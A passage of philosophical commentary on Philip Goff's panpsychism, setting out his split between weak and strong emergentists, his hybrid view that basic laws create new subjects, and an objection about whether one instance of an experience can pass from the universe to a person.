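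In that paper, Goff divides panpsychists according to whether they need extra basic laws. Weak emergentists do without them and face an explanatory gap like the physicalist's, which panpsychist zombies illustrate. Strong emergentists accept them and face an exclusion problem like the dualist's. This division differs slightly from the one between constitutive and non-constitutive panpsychism. Goff's earlier view, for example, was non-constitutive because it made human experience fundamental, but it was meant to do without brute laws.

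On the hybrid view, basic laws create new subjects, which take over experiences that the universe already had. Goff thinks this satisfies two constraints. The external constraint is that a theory must fit the empirical data. The internal constraint is that one could in principle deduce the facts about animal consciousness from whatever they emerge from, *including any basic laws*.

The internal constraint is easy to satisfy once the laws are included. An emergent dualist can deduce thirst from a brain state and a law that brains in that state produce thirst. Goff's theory therefore explains the existence of human subjects no better than dualism does, at least by this standard, because it now relies on a brute link instead of the intelligible one he sought in 2015.

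The hybrid view has an advantage over dualism in meeting the external constraint. It adds no new experiences that could interfere with physics, so Goff expects systems with human subjects to behave just like systems without them. This requires him to assume that the same instance of a property can pass from the universe to a person. Many philosophers think that an instance of a property belongs to its owner by definition, so a headache that passed from one person to another would be a new headache. If they are right, the person's thirst is a new experience, and Goff has to explain what it does.
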